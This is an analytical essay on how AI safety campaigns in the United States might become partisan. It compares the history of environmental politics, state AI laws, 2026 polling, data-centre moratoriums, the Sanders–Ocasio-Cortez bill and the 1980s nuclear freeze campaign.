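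The dates fit this explanation only partly. Karol notes that the League endorsed the Democratic presidential candidate in 1980, and that the Sierra Club, another large environmental group, did the same in 1984. If endorsements by campaign groups were enough to sort voters, the gap should have widened in the 1980s. One possible reason it did not is that Republican leaders sent mixed signals. Ronald Reagan sided with western opponents of land regulation, but he also championed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the Senate ratified unanimously. The League endorsed Reagan's opponent in 1980 because it felt threatened by his candidacy, so the alliance was partly a response to a division that already existed.

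*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* is more critical, arguing that Heninger showed that the parties divided but not that the movement's choices caused it. According to the review, Heninger found little evidence that environmentalists ignored Republicans or that a different strategy would have worked, and he could not come up with "a Republican Al Gore". The review instead suggests that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were both powerful and had irreconcilable interests, and that the conflict broke out in the 1990s because governments began to propose policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

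Campaign donations are consistent with this. In 1990, when Democrats controlled Congress, oil and gas companies gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans and coal companies gave 59%. Commercial banks split theirs almost evenly. Energy companies later gave overwhelmingly to Republicans. But donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so donations cannot show that money changed the party's position.

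The choice of remedy also helped make climate change a partisan issue. President Clinton's proposed energy tax of 1993 covered hydroelectric and nuclear power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, and gained exemptions for favoured industries before it failed. In 1997 the Senate unanimously opposed any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, but the administration negotiated such a treaty in Kyoto anyway. Both proposals were easy for Republicans to campaign against. The Montreal Protocol also regulated industry, but it covered a small group of chemicals that manufacturers could replace.

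Environmentalism did not have to become as partisan as it is in the United States. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* discusses a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country, and there was no significant gap in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. General political hostility does not explain the pattern, because France and South Korea are about as divided overall as the United States.

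Heninger takes this as evidence that individual decisions made the difference. But it also fits the industry explanation, since all these countries except Britain import nearly all their oil and gas. French politicians also had less to fight about, because Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen both wanted mostly nuclear electricity and neither planned to raise fuel taxes. Voters have fewer cues to follow when parties agree on a remedy or avoid the expensive ones.

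If alliances divided the parties over climate change, AI campaigners can protect themselves by choosing their partners carefully. If the conflict with industry divided them, a strict testing law could become partisan as soon as it threatened AI companies' profits, even if nobody had mentioned the climate.

### AI laws in the American states

The first state AI laws show the early stages of this process. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) identified four possible triggers of partisanship: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws from three states.

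The survey found wide agreement on general aims. About 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 45% supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties on either question. The parties disagreed about how strong the government's role should be. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans, and support for increasing the government's own expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans.

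These figures warrant caution because only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators Jacobson and colleagues wrote to replied (129, from 44 states). Those who did may be unusually interested in AI, and only about 43 were Democrats. They also answered before 2023, by which time ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public and newspapers were covering the debate over extinction.

The case studies explain more about how the triggers work.

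| Law | Main problem and remedy | Prominent voices | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial | Secrecy, public access to information about the software | Bail industry in favour | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Privacy, notice and consent | No witnesses in the House committee | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the same law | Racial bias, reports on applicants' race | Some concern for small businesses | Small group of Republicans against |
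| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination, companies test themselves | Civil rights groups against insurers | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, face recognition | Several harms, pause on purchases by police and schools | Six academics in favour | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, the bill's supporters first argued that the software could discriminate by race. Opponents denied that it did, and a defence lawyer pointed out that the existing bail system was already unfair to the poor. The Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, then focused on secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. The legislature removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and passed the rest unanimously. The bail industry helped to draft the bill because software that releases more defendants before trial threatens its business.

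Colorado offers the most useful comparison because it considered two AI bills a year apart. The insurance law only required companies to test their systems and report the results, with no means of enforcement, but it passed without Republican support. The face recognition law stopped purchases and still won some Republican votes. Strictness alone therefore did not determine whether a bill won bipartisan support. Jacobson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the witnesses. Insurers and civil rights groups, already familiar opponents, fought over the first bill, whereas academics dominated the hearings on the second and the AI developers who opposed it had few allies.

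One of the tactics involved is called *subsystem shopping*, which means placing an issue in the policy area where the politics are most favourable. Colorado's sponsors combined policing with schools, so the debate was not only about crime. In Idaho, a witness from a civil liberties group described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, its health programme for people on low incomes. The example helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about governments using computers they did not understand.

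Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they could not observe bills that failed because of partisanship. None of the laws concerned extinction, and no sponsor compared AI with another global threat. Agreement on a weak law may also be temporary. Republicans in Illinois may have accepted notice and consent requirements to avoid stricter rules, while Democrats may have seen the requirements as a first step towards stricter rules.

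### What a climate link would trigger

Linking AI risk to climate change could set off all four triggers. Climate change is already associated with one party. In a 2023 Pew survey of 21 policy priorities, protecting the environment and dealing with climate change had the largest partisan gaps, about ten points wider than the gap on the next issue. The available remedies are also contentious. The Environmental Law Institute's *Intelligence Report* mentions proposals to make companies disclose more about AI's environmental effects and to halt construction of new data centres.

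The groups likely to take part would also give legislators a partisan cue. The campaign group Environment America endorsed 45 candidates for the House of Representatives in 2016, 41 of them Democrats. If such groups testified for an AI bill, Republican legislators might treat it as an environmental bill even if most of its clauses concerned safety tests. The bill might also go to an environment committee, where members have argued about the same regulations for decades.

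Subsystem shopping could avoid some of this. Data centres are very unpopular in both parties, so a sponsor could write a bill about electricity prices or planning permission without mentioning the climate. Such a bill might win Republican votes, but it would limit data centres, and its supporters would have no particular reason to care whether anyone tested the AI models running in them.

The triggers concern how legislators react to proposals, and there is no direct evidence that merely comparing AI with climate change in a speech divides voters along party lines. The risk comes mainly from the environmental remedies and partners that tend to follow the comparison.

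### What a nuclear link would trigger

The nuclear link is harder to judge because whether it is partisan depends on the policy proposed. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches addresses a concern both parties share, and neither has an obvious reason to oppose it. A Democratic president endorsed the principle in 2024, and President Trump agreed in November 2026, according to his Treasury secretary, that people should take part in decisions about major military operations.

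Limits on other military uses of AI could divide the parties. In the survey of state legislators, 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed their benefits. So few legislators responded that, from sampling error alone, the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 points to more than 50. Someone who favors autonomous weapons may still want a human to control nuclear missiles. But the result suggests that a campaign would lose Republican support if it moved from nuclear launch decisions to military AI in general.

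The choice of speakers would probably matter as well. Retired commanders who warned about faulty warning systems would place the issue in defence policy, where Republicans are comfortable. Disarmament groups that used the same warning to argue for a smaller arsenal would be making a different demand, as would anyone who proposed a limit that bound American forces but not Chinese ones. Opponents could attack such a limit, like the Kyoto treaty, for restraining the United States while leaving its competitors free.

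### Where the parties stood in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the public was more divided on AI than the state legislators had been, but much less divided than it was on climate change. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

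About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The same was true of protecting workers. The parties differed on two other priorities that closely match issues campaigners might link to AI. Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm, and Republicans were more likely to stress competition with countries such as China.

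Competition with China may be the more serious source of division over AI safety, because it affects whether people will accept a slowdown at all. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet even without any mention of climate, they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

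Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40% the Democrats, a difference within the margin of error. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party. Ortutay and Sanders reported for the Associated Press that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI. Rothschild writes that the Democrats lack a unified position and that some Republicans are more cautious about AI than Trump.

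If voters follow their leaders, Trump's position matters more than those of other Republicans, but his has changed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

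*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, took place on the two days after the "hoax" remark.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is the higher priority in AI | 80% | 73% |
| Innovation is the higher priority in AI | 10% | 18% |
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% |
| Not sure about Trump's handling of AI | 10% | 42% |

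Most Republicans liked Trump but had not adopted his enthusiasm for rapid development. Two days may have been too short for his remark to spread, and there is no earlier version of the poll to show whether it changed any minds. But many Republicans were undecided, which suggests that partisan sorting had not gone far and that a clear, consistent message from Trump could still move many people in either direction.

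### Lovely's case for partisan support

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to fear partisanship. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, argued in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that partisans who take up a popular cause benefit from it without harming it. He agrees that a more hostile right would be bad for AI safety but does not expect partisan support to cause that hostility. He thinks the way to influence Trump is to make AI a much more prominent issue with the help of people who have big audiences, many of whom are partisan. He wants campaigners to support right-wing groups for the same reason.

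Lovely's main premise is that popularity protects an issue. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, came out against Flock cameras, which read car number plates, many people on the right said they agreed with him despite disliking him.

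The history of environmental policy is a strong counterexample. The cause once had over 70% support in both parties, but Republican support collapsed after the parties took sides. Republican support for the Green New Deal also fell sharply within months. Lovely could reply that people who favoured environmental spending in 1990 had not agreed to an energy tax, and that the tax, not the spending, became unpopular. That objection is fair, but it also applies to AI, because a legislator can infer little about support for a costly law from 80% support for human control.

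Lovely's examples also involve an easier task than pausing AI development. Trump could end a tariff by himself, and doing so pleased investors. A pause would require him to start something new that investors might hate, as Lovely acknowledges. The people who praised Sanders's position chose to comment on it, so their praise does not show how Republicans who stayed silent reacted.

A second premise is that AI safety is now popular and salient enough for his rule to apply. The polls support the claim of popularity for safety in general, but not for a slowdown that might help China. Salience is more doubtful, since voters ranked the economy and living costs well above AI just before the midterm elections.

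Lovely also assumes that partisans will bring the issue attention. Heninger tested a version of this idea by counting phrases in books. Mentions of acid rain, deforestation and the ozone layer peaked in the early 1990s and fell as environmental policy became partisan. Mentions of climate change levelled off, then grew again from the mid-2000s, when the parties were already far apart. This is weak evidence, because books respond slowly and the environmental movement had changed its focus, but it doesn't suggest that partisan conflict reliably attracts attention.

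Lovely expects right-wing groups to accept funding from donors who also support the left, unless the donor is as famously partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. Companies often give to both parties, as the banks did in the 1990s. But banks that give to gain access to legislators have no public cause to protect. Voters may react differently when they learn who paid for a campaign about human extinction.

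Whether Trump is the key decision-maker depends on what campaigners want. If they want an emergency pause before his term ends in January 2029, his decision could matter more than anyone else's, and pressure from Democrats might help by making inaction politically damaging. A lasting law would also need support from Republicans in Congress. Karol cites research showing that parties enact few major laws alone, even in a polarised period. Democrats did pass the Inflation Reduction Act alone, but Republicans cut much of its climate policy three years later.

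Environmental policy became less stable after the parties divided over it. Heninger counted more major environmental laws and amendments from the 1960s to the 1980s than in the decades that followed. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents instead acted alone on the Paris climate agreement, which Obama joined, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Congress has become more divided on most subjects since the 1980s, so partisanship over the environment probably explains only part of the change.

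Lovely's advice is less likely than his theory to make AI safety partisan, because he wants support from both sides. If Sanders and a popular conservative broadcaster both demanded AI tests, voters would get no clear signal that the issue belonged to one party, and the campaign could reach both parties' supporters without pushing them to opposite sides. The risk arises if only one side joins. An environmental group might join within weeks while conservative groups hesitate, and campaigners would have to decide whether to wait.

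## Alliances between AI safety campaigns and other movements

The burden a partner places on a campaign depends on what the two agree to share. In a one-demand alliance, organisations support the same measure for their own reasons and owe each other nothing afterwards. Members of a lasting coalition share staff, money or a platform, so they have to keep agreeing as new questions come up. An organisation that adopts a second cause commits itself even further, because it asks its own supporters to accept both causes.

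An AI safety group that wants a testing law could testify beside an environmental group at one hearing. It could also join that group in a permanent campaign against large technology companies, or start campaigning for emission cuts itself. A conservative legislator might overlook the shared hearing but would probably take the campaign for emission cuts as a sign that the group sides with the opposing party.

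### When broad coalitions win

Research on protest movements offers some evidence that campaigns do better with many allies and few demands. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Groups with a single issue succeeded more often than groups with several, and groups that split into factions did worse. Other sociologists reanalysed his cases and found that groups with more allies also did better, as did groups with specific, limited goals. These are only correlations, and the allies may not have caused the success, because a popular demand may both attract allies and win without their help.

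In *When Diversity Works*, the political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk compared lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions of different kinds of interests did better on issues the public was following, but not on obscure ones. This is probably because politicians under public scrutiny value a sign of wide support, whereas on a technical rule, coalition members spend time agreeing on a position that few people notice. AI became much more prominent in 2026, so broad alliances may be more useful to AI campaigners than they were in 2023. The details of a testing standard may still be obscure enough that a small group of experts would do as well as a broad alliance.

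Allies can also leave. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 people at American antiwar protests between 2007 and 2009. Many Democrats had joined because they opposed a Republican president, and they stopped coming after their party won, even though the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. An AI campaign that grows by recruiting Trump's opponents could shrink the same way after the next presidential election.

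AI campaigners have also clashed with each other. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the reaction to a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but researchers who work on bias and discrimination objected that it distracted from present harms. Some also resented what they saw as better funding and political access for people worried about extinction. Bristow and colleagues argue that the two groups support many of the same policies and that stereotypes exaggerate their differences. They did not test whether cooperation would achieve more policy change. Their account does show that organisations can agree on many policies and still distrust each other.

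### The argument against a second cause

A July 2026 essay, *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She warns people on television and testifies before Congress, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, so people begin to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid.

The essay argues that AI safety has to engage in politics, since it asks governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties, but objects to "hobby politics", such as public opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on other issues, that prominent figures keep their other causes private, and that the movement recruit champions on both the left and the right.

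One premise is that opponents will exploit a campaign's positions on unrelated issues. The essay's example is climate change, which fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting as a left-wing cause. Activists supposedly made this easier by commenting on every fashionable issue, but the essay contains no data on their contribution. It also offers two other explanations, that the remedies threatened certain industries and that they resembled policies the left already wanted. Both apply to AI regulation, and would still apply if campaigners avoided unrelated issues such as zoning.

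A recent case suggests that opponents exploit associations, and that message discipline offers limited protection. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer, organised protests against data centres in 2026. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, conservative outlets disavowed the group, and critics accused it of being a left-aligned front. Liberals carrying anti-Trump signs had turned up at its protests. The group's spokesman had supported Trump since 2016, so critics were attacking the group for who attended its protests, not for its opinions on other subjects.

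The premise that unrelated positions repel potential supporters has better evidence, at least for party endorsements. In an experiment, Floyd Zhang told some Americans that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles about vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Opinions on policy may do less damage than endorsements. When John Kotcher and colleagues showed people statements by a fictional climate scientist, most kinds of advocacy did not reduce his credibility, but a call for more nuclear power plants did. No experiment has tested how people respond when an AI researcher comments on housing.

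The author's remaining premise, that focus signals sincerity, has the least evidence. One commenter cited Richard Stallman, a free software campaigner who posts about climate change almost daily, along with many other subjects. The commenter never doubted that Stallman believed climate change was an existential threat. The author answered that Stallman's habit of sharing opinions had harmed his main cause, and pointed to his resignation as president of the Free Software Foundation. That answer is about people disliking Stallman's opinions rather than doubting his sincerity, so it supports the author's premise about repelling supporters.

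### The case for joining the left

Another commenter thought AI safety campaigners should ally with the left, because much of the left already wants to restrain AI companies and the right has no comparable position. The commenter also thought that people worried about AI joined commercial laboratories partly because they were "allergic to the left", and that more of them might have opposed the laboratories from outside if they had belonged to a movement suspicious of the profit motive.

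The essay's author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam that doesn't work, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it will become too powerful. The commenter named two left-wing writers who had mentioned human extinction, but another participant thought they had mentioned it for rhetorical effect in complaints about culture. The author also named Republicans worried about AI, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, and noted that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least the 2028 election.

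Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers AI and labour, gave some support to the author's view of the left. He told Understanding AI, in *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". But Sanders is himself one of the most prominent people on the left. The left is divided on existential risk, and AI campaigners could work with the part that shares Sanders's concern.

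Two other replies question how the essay divides the causes. Some campaigners think AI risk, war and climate change all come from people's failure to coordinate. If so, working on one does not distract from the others. Another commenter pointed out that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action, and suggested that AI will divide nationalists from internationalists more than right from left. American disagreement over competition with China fits that prediction fairly well.

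The essay leaves open the difficult case of a pause on building data centres. Supporting a pause is part of an AI safety group's main work if it would slow dangerous AI development, but a second cause if it would only protect rivers and electricity bills.

### Who opposed data centres

Opposition to data centres grew from local planning disputes. On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar project. More than 100 spoke, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. One organiser said the opponents ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew.

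More than 100 communities had adopted data center moratoriums by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. State legislatures were more hesitant. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress* lists 15 states that had considered a ban or moratorium by 1 July. The proposals had failed in six, and only New York's had passed the legislature without a veto. Maine's legislature approved the first statewide moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to Connecticut Public's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026), the sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, said earlier votes had fallen short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

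The groups involved wanted different things.

| Group | Main aims | View of a construction pause |
|---|---|---|
| Local residents | Protect water, land, quiet and electricity bills | For, in their own area |
| Environmental groups | Cut pollution and fossil fuel use, require clean power | For, across a state or the country |
| Construction unions | Jobs building data centres | Often against |
| Actors' and writers' unions | Limits on AI in employment contracts | Not their main demand |
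| AI safety groups | Stop or slow the most capable AI systems | Some in favour, but mostly focused on AI companies |

Labour was divided because data centres create construction jobs, while the AI they run may threaten other jobs. Mark McManus, president of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said New York's moratorium killed "good-paying union jobs". Merchant doubted that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy. Unions can still be useful partners on particular bills. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed a California AI safety bill in 2024, although Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

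AI safety groups were running a largely separate campaign. On 21 March 2026 about 200 people joined "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco, which Understanding AI describes as the largest AI safety protest in American history. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called for each AI company to pause if everyone else did, a demand he chose because the companies' leaders and employees might accept it. He said he had not tried to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. Some AI safety advocates also think residents greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use, which makes it awkward to campaign with them.

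Attempts to cooperate have caused friction. In February, the safety group Pause AI held a protest in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended because he feared extinction, complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

The two sides have also backed different candidates. In January, 11 groups, including the Climate and Community Institute, complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had close ties to technology companies, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported. Two months later, a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported one of those leaders, Representative Valerie Foushee, in a primary against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee won narrowly.

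### New York's moratorium

New York has gone further than any other state. On 4 June 2026 its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which combined a one-year pause on large data centres with rules on clean energy and water. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, the bill would also have required builders to pay prevailing wages and use apprentices, and required large data centres to fund benefits for local communities.

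About 100 organisations urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in a letter published by Food &amp; Water Watch (2026), an environmental campaign group. They included climate, religious, peace and progressive groups, but no recognisable AI safety group and no union. The letter covers electricity bills, pollution, water, land and noise, and does not mention any danger from AI itself. Chapters of 350 and Third Act, two organisations that Bill McKibben helped to found, signed the letter. McKibben had also signed the 2023 statement, but the climate movement had not made AI safety one of its demands as a result.

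Hochul did not sign the bill at that point, but issued a narrower executive order on 14 July. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order suspends certain state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 40,000 American homes. The bill's pause would have started at 20 megawatts. The order lasts until officials finish a review of energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul expected this to take up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

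Environmental groups got part of what they wanted. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the pause but criticised Hochul for bypassing a bill that would have required data centres to use 90% renewable energy by 2040. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, toured the state, including Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign it.

The order does not require anyone to test an AI model. The review does not cover what companies will do with the computers, and a company can train any model it likes in a data centre that already has its permits. New York regulates AI risk through a different law, the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most capable models. Hochul signed it in late 2025, months before the moratorium, and its supporters did not need the data centre coalition to pass it.

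### The Sanders proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders tried to join the two campaigns. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the country. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would keep the ban in place until Congress had met all of these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity".
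- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise household bills or worsen climate change, receive no subsidies, and create union jobs.
- Communities can reject a data centre.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. This policy package includes a form of linkage, because companies could not build again until Congress had regulated them. In principle, this gives companies a reason to lobby for an AI safety law. But a safety law alone would not end the moratorium, so they might find it easier to fight the whole bill than to accept all its conditions.

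Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made a similar objection in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She called the bill "a progressive policy grab bag" and argued that attaching so many problems to one solution made it less likely that Congress would solve any of them. She preferred having a government institute with real authority run mandatory tests of the most capable models. She also feared that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety look like a left-wing issue, though she thought it might instead push Republicans to develop their own ideas.

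A reader defended the bill as a way to build a coalition. People worried about jobs or the environment might listen to a warning about AI risk from someone who took their concerns seriously, and a later version could contain better safety rules. This hope is reasonable, but the main danger so far is that the sponsors may play down AI risk when they describe the bill. Sanders's announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things the bill would protect. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although the bill's text kept it and Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm".

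The House version had nine cosponsors in June, all Democrats. In PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press had expected neither chamber to advance the proposal. Politicians were much more willing to accept its restrictions on data centres than its warning about AI. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's separate call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, though Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna supported data centre pauses to varying degrees. Several candidates in that year's elections also supported such pauses, including Republicans running for the Senate in Michigan and for governor in Pennsylvania.

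### Fewer data centres, or the same ones elsewhere

In November 2026, voters supported restrictions or bans on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that two Democrats who had campaigned on data centres won in Texas. James Talarico, elected senator, had promised to end a tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor, had called for a moratorium. The Texas results cannot show how many votes the issue won them, since both also campaigned on much else.

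Understanding AI cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap, which found that local opposition led to the cancellation of more than 25 projects, worth over $50 billion, in 2025. About 40% of projects that met opposition were cancelled.

Some data centre projects reappeared elsewhere. After one developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it planned a similar data centre about a hundred miles north. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it affected many of the same people. According to Purser, Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and companies committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

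New York is also a small part of the data centre market. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, less than 6% of Virginia's 11,275. But 39 applications for very large data centres were pending in New York, so the order could prevent a lot of growth there.

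Even a net reduction in data centre construction might not slow the most dangerous work. Suppose a company plans ten equal data centres, opponents stop four, and the company builds three of those elsewhere. It then has 10% less new computing power than planned. If it prioritises its largest training run and sells less computing to customers, it can still finish its most capable model on time. A shortage slows that model only if the company can't make up for it by cutting other uses, or if it delays a site needed for the training run.

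A national moratorium could create such a shortage, and its ban on upgrades would make existing sites less useful over time. Widespread local bans might also create one if developers ran out of willing communities. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that analysts expected the midterm results to slow construction, whereas Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that local pauses will not slow it nationally. By late 2026 the rules had led developers to move some projects and cancel others, but there was no evidence that they had delayed a leading AI model or made one safer.

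### The statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried almost the opposite strategy in October 2025. Its statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably. It named no other threat and included no rules on jobs, energy or discrimination. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon from the right and the Democrat Susan Rice.

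The alliance had only one demand, so Bannon and Rice did not have to agree on taxes or immigration, join an organisation, or appear together again. The demand also directly addressed the danger, unlike a limit on water use. It went further than the one-sentence statement of 2023 because it called for a policy, a prohibition, and supporters could judge whether a government had adopted it.

No government had done so by early December 2026. The statement did not specify which systems would count as superintelligence, who would inspect the companies, or what would happen to a country that refused. Leaving these questions open made it easier for people with different politics to sign, but legislators would have to answer them, and some signatories would probably dislike the answers. For example, Bannon might reject an international inspection body that Rice would accept.

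The statement did provide material for later campaigns. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez quoted its demand in their bill's findings, along with the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But the bill combined that demand with conditions on union labour, subsidies and climate change, and it had no Republican cosponsors when it was introduced. The organisers of a one-demand alliance cannot stop a partner from putting the demand in a package that other signatories would never support.

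The statement asked for what AI safety campaigners want and had prominent supporters in both parties, but it had no organised voters who could punish a politician for ignoring it. The data centre movement had such voters in hundreds of towns, but most of them had different goals from the AI safety campaigners.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s built a mass movement around a single demand. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support this without agreeing about Soviet intentions or wanting complete disarmament, and it was easy to put to a vote. Churches, unions, doctors and town councils endorsed it. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of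 the nine states that voted on them.

The organisers of the New York march had argued for months about its demands. Some wanted the demands to cover racism, military intervention abroad and cuts to social programmes, while others feared that a longer list would drive away moderate supporters. They kept the march united, but the dispute took up time they could have spent recruiting.

Congress responded less strongly than voters. In May 1983 the House of Representatives weakened a freeze resolution with amendments and then passed it by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected it. Later that May the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile that the freeze was supposed to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze.

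Support for the freeze also had less effect on elections than campaigners had hoped. Polls usually found that more than 70% of Americans favoured a freeze, but in 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won almost 59% of the vote. If voters resembled the people in those polls, more than a quarter of them supported both the freeze and Reagan. For many people, the freeze was not important enough to change their vote.

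The movement may still have influenced policy. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, because Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 changed what the Soviet Union would accept. The campaign probably made negotiation more attractive to Reagan, though he did not accept its demand.

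In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, to form an organisation later called Peace Action. It worked on military spending and foreign wars as well as nuclear weapons. It lost many members as the Cold War ended, though a group devoted only to the freeze would probably have lost them too. Peace Action's New York branch signed the letter on data centres in 2026.

### Joining nuclear and climate campaigns

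Campaigners have often tried to connect nuclear weapons with the environment. The most successful attempt relied on a causal connection. In the 1950s, scientists and parents' groups publicised that radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was entering milk and children's teeth. Their campaign brought in people who had no opinion on military strategy and contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

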